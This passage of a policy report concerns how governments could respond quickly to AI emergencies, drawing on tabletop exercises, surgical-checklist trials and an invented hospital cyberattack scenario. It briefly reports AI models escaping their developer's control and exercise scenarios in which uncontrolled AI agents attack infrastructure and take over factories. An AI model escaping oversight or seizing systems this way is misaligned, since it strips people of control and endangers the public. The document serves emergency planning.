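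Publishing the reasons for each order is the best answer to fears of political misuse, because it lets outsiders compare orders. If the Secretary suspends one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, a written explanation makes the difference visible. In a letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition asked the White House on 9 September to publish its framework for reviewing models. Until the White House publishes it, citizens cannot tell whether officials have followed their own rules.

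Some of the evidence will have to stay secret. The FRONTIER Act has a workable rule for its evaluators' reports: a developer may redact them to protect security or trade secrets if the public version describes what was removed and why. Congress could apply the same rule to emergency orders and have the Secretary publish a redacted version within a day or two. But the rule gives officials 30 days to settle a dispute over a redaction. That is tolerable for a report published twice a year, but a 14-day order could expire before anyone outside the government learned the reason for it.

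## Deciding under time pressure

A legal power to stop a model is useful in an emergency only if officials can get as far as using it. The response has six stages, from noticing the danger to carrying out the order. A plan can make some stages much quicker but hardly affects others.

### Where the hours go

| Stage | What has to happen | What slows it | What a plan can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Somebody notices that a model is doing something dangerous, or could | Nobody is watching, or staff dismiss an alert | A little: it can require monitoring, but only for dangers somebody has thought of |
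| **Attribution** | Investigators find out which model is involved, who is running it and whether they meant harm | Several companies hold the records, and attackers hide | Some: companies keep records, and experts are on call |
| **Notification** | The government hears about it | People do not know whom to tell, or whether they have to | A great deal: one number to ring, and a clear duty to ring it |
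| **Convening** | The people who must decide start talking | Nights, holidays and arguments over who should attend | A great deal: named people and deputies |
| **Decision** | An official chooses a response | Doubtful evidence, and disagreement about who should bear the cost | Some: the options and legal papers are ready |
| **Execution** | A company carries out the order | It lacks the technical means, or the order doesn't fit its systems | A great deal, if the company has practised |

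Detection is the hardest stage for a government to speed up. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least nine days to notice that its models had escaped. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with few independent checks on either.

Attribution is difficult partly because one attack can involve several models. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker from China who allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Investigators who found the Claude requests first might easily have blamed the wrong model for the theft.

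When stages run one after another, saving time in one achieves little if another is very slow. If detection takes nine days and everything else takes three, a plan that halves everything else shortens the response only from 12 days to 10.5. Some stages can overlap, however. If a hospital reports an attack before anyone knows which model was involved, officials can meet while investigators identify it. That may save more time than speeding up any one stage, though the officials will start their meeting knowing less.

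### What exercises have found

Much of the evidence about how officials would decide in an AI crisis comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through decisions in an invented emergency. RAND runs a large series called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing, often playing the president's senior national security advisers. They hear a briefing and discuss what to recommend, then hear a second briefing in which the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

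*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a game that uses the Robot Insurgency scenario. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and have begun taking over factories.

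Their preferred response depended on who they thought was to blame. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's immediate help to lock down networks if the agents were acting by themselves. A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first few hours would have been hard to undo.

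Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest systems, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do so. In one run, participants realised that the agents would probably have got into the communications networks needed to coordinate a response.

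*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier point in a crisis, when officials are not yet sure they are in one. The researchers ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The participants had no agreed trigger for treating the attacks as a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

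The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of government. Officials also could not reliably judge the model's risks themselves and had to depend on what the developer told them. In the second round, the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT when a rival released an equally capable open model with few safeguards. Specific advice to the most exposed organisations seemed more useful than either a broad warning or silence.

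*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise on biological weapons with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only strengthened existing ones, and on whether they preferred to restrict models or pursue particular groups. Faster meetings would not have settled this disagreement. The capability participants most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would speed up detection.

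In another scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task, within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants disagreed about how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials who bypass those procedures to save time may also skip the checks they contain. A government could reduce that danger by writing a faster procedure that keeps the most important checks.

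In a simulation on 8 April 2025, participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). He added that it seemed impossible to write one that covered everything.

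The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had already tried out a plan in two exercises in 2024. The exercises brought together companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives their main aim as finding better ways to share information about AI security incidents. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together. Such a playbook can help people notify each other and meet sooner, but it is much less help to an official deciding whether to withdraw a model.

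#### What exercises cannot show

None of these exercises can show that a plan improves decisions, because the organisers did not compare groups with a plan to groups without one. People who have just spent two hours in a crisis without a plan will naturally say they want one. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made playbooks to criticise. It would be more informative to give the playbook to only half the groups and see whether those groups did better.

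RAND's format also leaves out several of the stages. The participants are already in the room and an expert tells them what has happened, so nobody has to detect the danger or work out whom to call. In Robot Insurgency, the scenario then moves forward a week whatever they decide. The exercise can therefore show what people argue about, but not how long they would need to respond in a real crisis.

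In most of these scenarios the danger was real, so the exercises provide little evidence about false alarms. A group that acted quickly and firmly in Robot Insurgency might have done the same if the intelligence had been wrong.

### A trial of surgical checklists

Surgeons have made the kind of comparison that the AI exercises lack. Cardiac arrest and massive bleeding happen fairly often in a large hospital, but any one surgeon or nurse may rarely see them. The team then has to remember the right steps in the right order under great stress, so a crisis checklist sets them out in advance.

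In the *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues tested 17 operating-room teams from three institutions in 106 simulated crises. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Every team did better with checklists. Overall, teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. After adjusting for factors such as scenario, practice and fatigue, the researchers estimated that checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72 per cent, with a plausible range of 58 to 82 per cent.

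Other simulations had similar results. In a 2011 pilot, teams missed 4 per cent of critical steps with checklists and 24 per cent without them, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists for Surgical Crises* (2013). *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes a study of a simulated surgical ward in which a written aid reduced missed steps from 33 to 10 per cent.

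These studies measured whether people followed the guidelines, and no real patients were at risk. Checklists also don't always help. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in which primary care staff dealt with simulated emergencies in their own workplaces, and it found that checklists had no significant effect. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and they used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 76 per cent of the time. A checklist can remind a nurse to give adrenaline, but it doesn't teach the nurse to use the injector. Similarly, an order drafted in advance will achieve little if the company has never practised restricting its model.

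#### Where the comparison breaks down

The original surgical checklists covered 12 of the most frequent operating-room crises, such as a blocked airway, a fire or a severe allergic reaction. Doctors already had good evidence about how to handle these crises, and the trial measured how reliably teams followed that advice. Nobody has comparable evidence about how best to respond to an escaped AI model, so officials might complete every step on their list and still do the wrong things.

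A surgical checklist is also used by one team, in one room, on one patient, with no adversary trying to make it fail. In an AI crisis, several agencies and companies have to agree on what to do, some of them will lose money, and an attacker may have read the plan.

Still, two of the surgical checklists suggest a way to prepare for an unfamiliar crisis. They deal with low blood pressure and low oxygen, signs with many possible causes, and a team can start treating them while it looks for the cause. A government could likewise write a plan for AI agents breaking into hospitals without assuming which model they use or who sent them. Participants in Robot Insurgency had to look for similar steps, ones that make sense whoever is responsible, in the middle of the game.

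### A fast plan or one that fits

Huang's doubt is about the central difficulty in planning for AI emergencies, which is how specific to make the plan. Officials can act quickly on a plan with exact instructions, but it may not fit the crisis they face. A plan that covers only who should meet and what they should consider will suit almost any crisis, but officials will still have to make the hardest choices during the crisis itself.

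A rough calculation can help officials choose between a specific plan and a general one. Suppose the specific plan lets them act after six hours if it fits the crisis. If it doesn't fit, they lose time finding that out and act only after four days. The general plan lets them act after two days in either case. As in the earlier break-even example, an immediate response would avert 80 per cent of the loss, and this share shrinks with each day of delay. The table shows the share averted in each case and how likely the specific plan must be to fit the crisis to be the better choice.

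| How fast a response loses its effect | Specific plan, if it fits | General plan | Specific plan, if it doesn't fit | Chance of fitting needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 per cent a day | 78.0% | 65.5% | 53.6% | 49% |
| About 40 per cent a day | 70.6% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 31% |

When the danger grows quickly, a government can therefore accept a plan that is more likely to be wrong. But the table includes only the delay from a plan that does not fit, not the damage officials may do by acting on it before they notice the mistake. If that damage equals a tenth of the possible loss, then in the slower crisis the specific plan must have a 64 per cent chance of fitting, up from 49 per cent.

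A government should write its most specific instructions for steps that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong, such as preserving records or warning hospitals. For a step like withdrawing a widely used model, it should decide in advance who will make the choice and prepare the paperwork, but leave the choice open until officials know more.

### Making a hasty decision less dangerous

Officials can begin with steps that they can reverse, which lets them act before they are sure. But they may try one mild step after another while the danger grows, so a plan should say when they must move on to a stronger step. Some steps also can't be fully reversed, because an attacker who notices a new restriction may speed up or hide, and lifting the restriction won't change that.

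A plan can set a default that takes effect if officials don't make a decision in time. For example, a developer might have to stop giving a model to new users if no official responds to its report within 12 hours. The restriction would end after two days unless somebody renewed it. But busy officials may renew a restriction out of habit, or let a necessary one lapse because the person responsible is asleep. The plan should have the duty officer ring the decision-maker several hours before the restriction ends.

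Delegating authority means officials don't have to wait for a minister to decide. The US Army considered a version of this in an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and the military's Cyber Command. It was set in a 2027 cyber war in which an enemy used AI to launch attacks that kept adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense reported that Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, wondered afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should vary with the situation.

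For a civilian government, the more practical question is how junior the human decision-maker can be. At 3 a.m., a duty officer could reasonably restrict a model for a day or order a company to preserve its records, but would be poorly placed to judge whether the country's hospitals could manage without that model for a month. Delegated powers should therefore be narrow and brief, and the law has to allow the delegation.

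Requiring a second official to agree makes a government less likely to act on a false warning but more likely to miss a true one. Suppose each of two officials would approve action on 20 per cent of false warnings and 90 per cent of true ones. If they judge independently and both must agree, they will act on 4 per cent of false warnings instead of 20, but miss 19 per cent of true ones instead of 10. A second signature adds little if both officials rely on the same briefing, so it would help if one heard from the developer and the other from the AI security institute. There should also be a rule for when the second official can't be reached, such as letting the first take only the mildest step alone.

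Drills keep the plan usable. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes that essential skills for rare surgical emergencies decay over time, and officials who handle one AI crisis every few years would have the same problem. Evidence that drills improve real outcomes is limited. Patient Safety Solutions wrote in 2013 that no definitive study had shown simulation exercises to improve safety, even in aviation or nuclear power, where they are widely accepted. But a drill can still reveal that a company cannot do what the plan assumes.

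Several groups have begun to practise their responses, but mostly separately. In July 2026, US lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop drills on AI risks to finance, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). AI companies are rehearsing too, and Curi reports that their executives expect a public revolt after a catastrophe and are planning mainly how to educate members of Congress. Joint drills would be better preparation for the first few hours after a warning, particularly if they began without notice on a weekend and sometimes turned out to be false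 alarms.

### Seventy-two hours, twice

In an invented country, criminals begin breaking into hospitals' appointment systems at 6 p.m. on a Friday. They use an open model running on servers rented from two cloud companies, and they will get into one more hospital every hour until somebody closes those servers. Before the attack, they asked a popular hosted model for help with their code, so the first traces point to the hosted model. The law lets officials restrict a model or close the servers.

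| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Hour 4: a hospital notices the intrusion | Hour 4: the same |
| **Notification** | Hour 14: the police pass the report to the cyber agency | Hour 5: the hospital rings a 24-hour line |
| **Convening** | Hour 26: four departments meet | Hour 6: a duty officer holds a call |
| **First decision** | Hour 44: close the servers | Hour 8: restrict the hosted model for 24 hours |
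| **Correct attribution** | Hour 30: the developer's records clear its model | Hour 16: the same records, sooner |
| **Second decision** | None needed | Hour 17: lift the restriction and close the servers |
| **Execution complete** | Hour 60 | Hour 20 |
| **Hospitals affected** | 60 | 20 |

Without a plan, the government loses ten hours because the hospital reports the attack to the local police. Departments then argue over who is in charge. By the time they are ready to act, the developer has searched its records and found that the attack is not running on its model. Ministers therefore make the right decision on their first attempt, at hour 44. One cloud company shuts down its servers promptly, but the other asks for a court order and does not shut its servers down until hour 60.

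With a plan, the duty officer decides in eight hours, but makes the wrong decision. The drafters wrote the plan after an earlier jailbreak, and they instructed the officer to restrict any hosted model that appears in the traces of an attack on hospitals. A second official reads the same traces and agrees. The restriction does not affect the criminals, but it cuts off the appointment software's engineers, who had been using the model to write a repair. They make no progress for nine hours. The repair needs 24 hours of work, so the engineers, who started at hour 6, finish at hour 39. Without a plan, they hear of the flaw at hour 14, work without interruption and finish at hour 38.

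The plan still saves 40 hospitals, because everyone knows whom to ring and the cloud companies have practised closing servers. But it was written around the model instead of the attack, and that mistake lets the criminals into nine hospitals that a better plan would have protected. Under a plan written around the attack, the officer could have ordered the servers closed at hour 8, whoever was using them, and the companies would have finished by hour 11. The plan should also have described the expected effect of restricting the model. If the hosted model had been running the attack, the break-ins would have stopped soon after the restriction. An officer who checked at hour 10 would have seen that they were continuing.

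The result also depends on someone reviewing the case again. If the restriction had been open-ended and the duty officer had considered the case closed, officials might not have returned to it until 9 a.m. on Monday (hour 63). They would then have finished closing the servers at hour 66, and the criminals would have reached six more hospitals than in the scenario with no plan.
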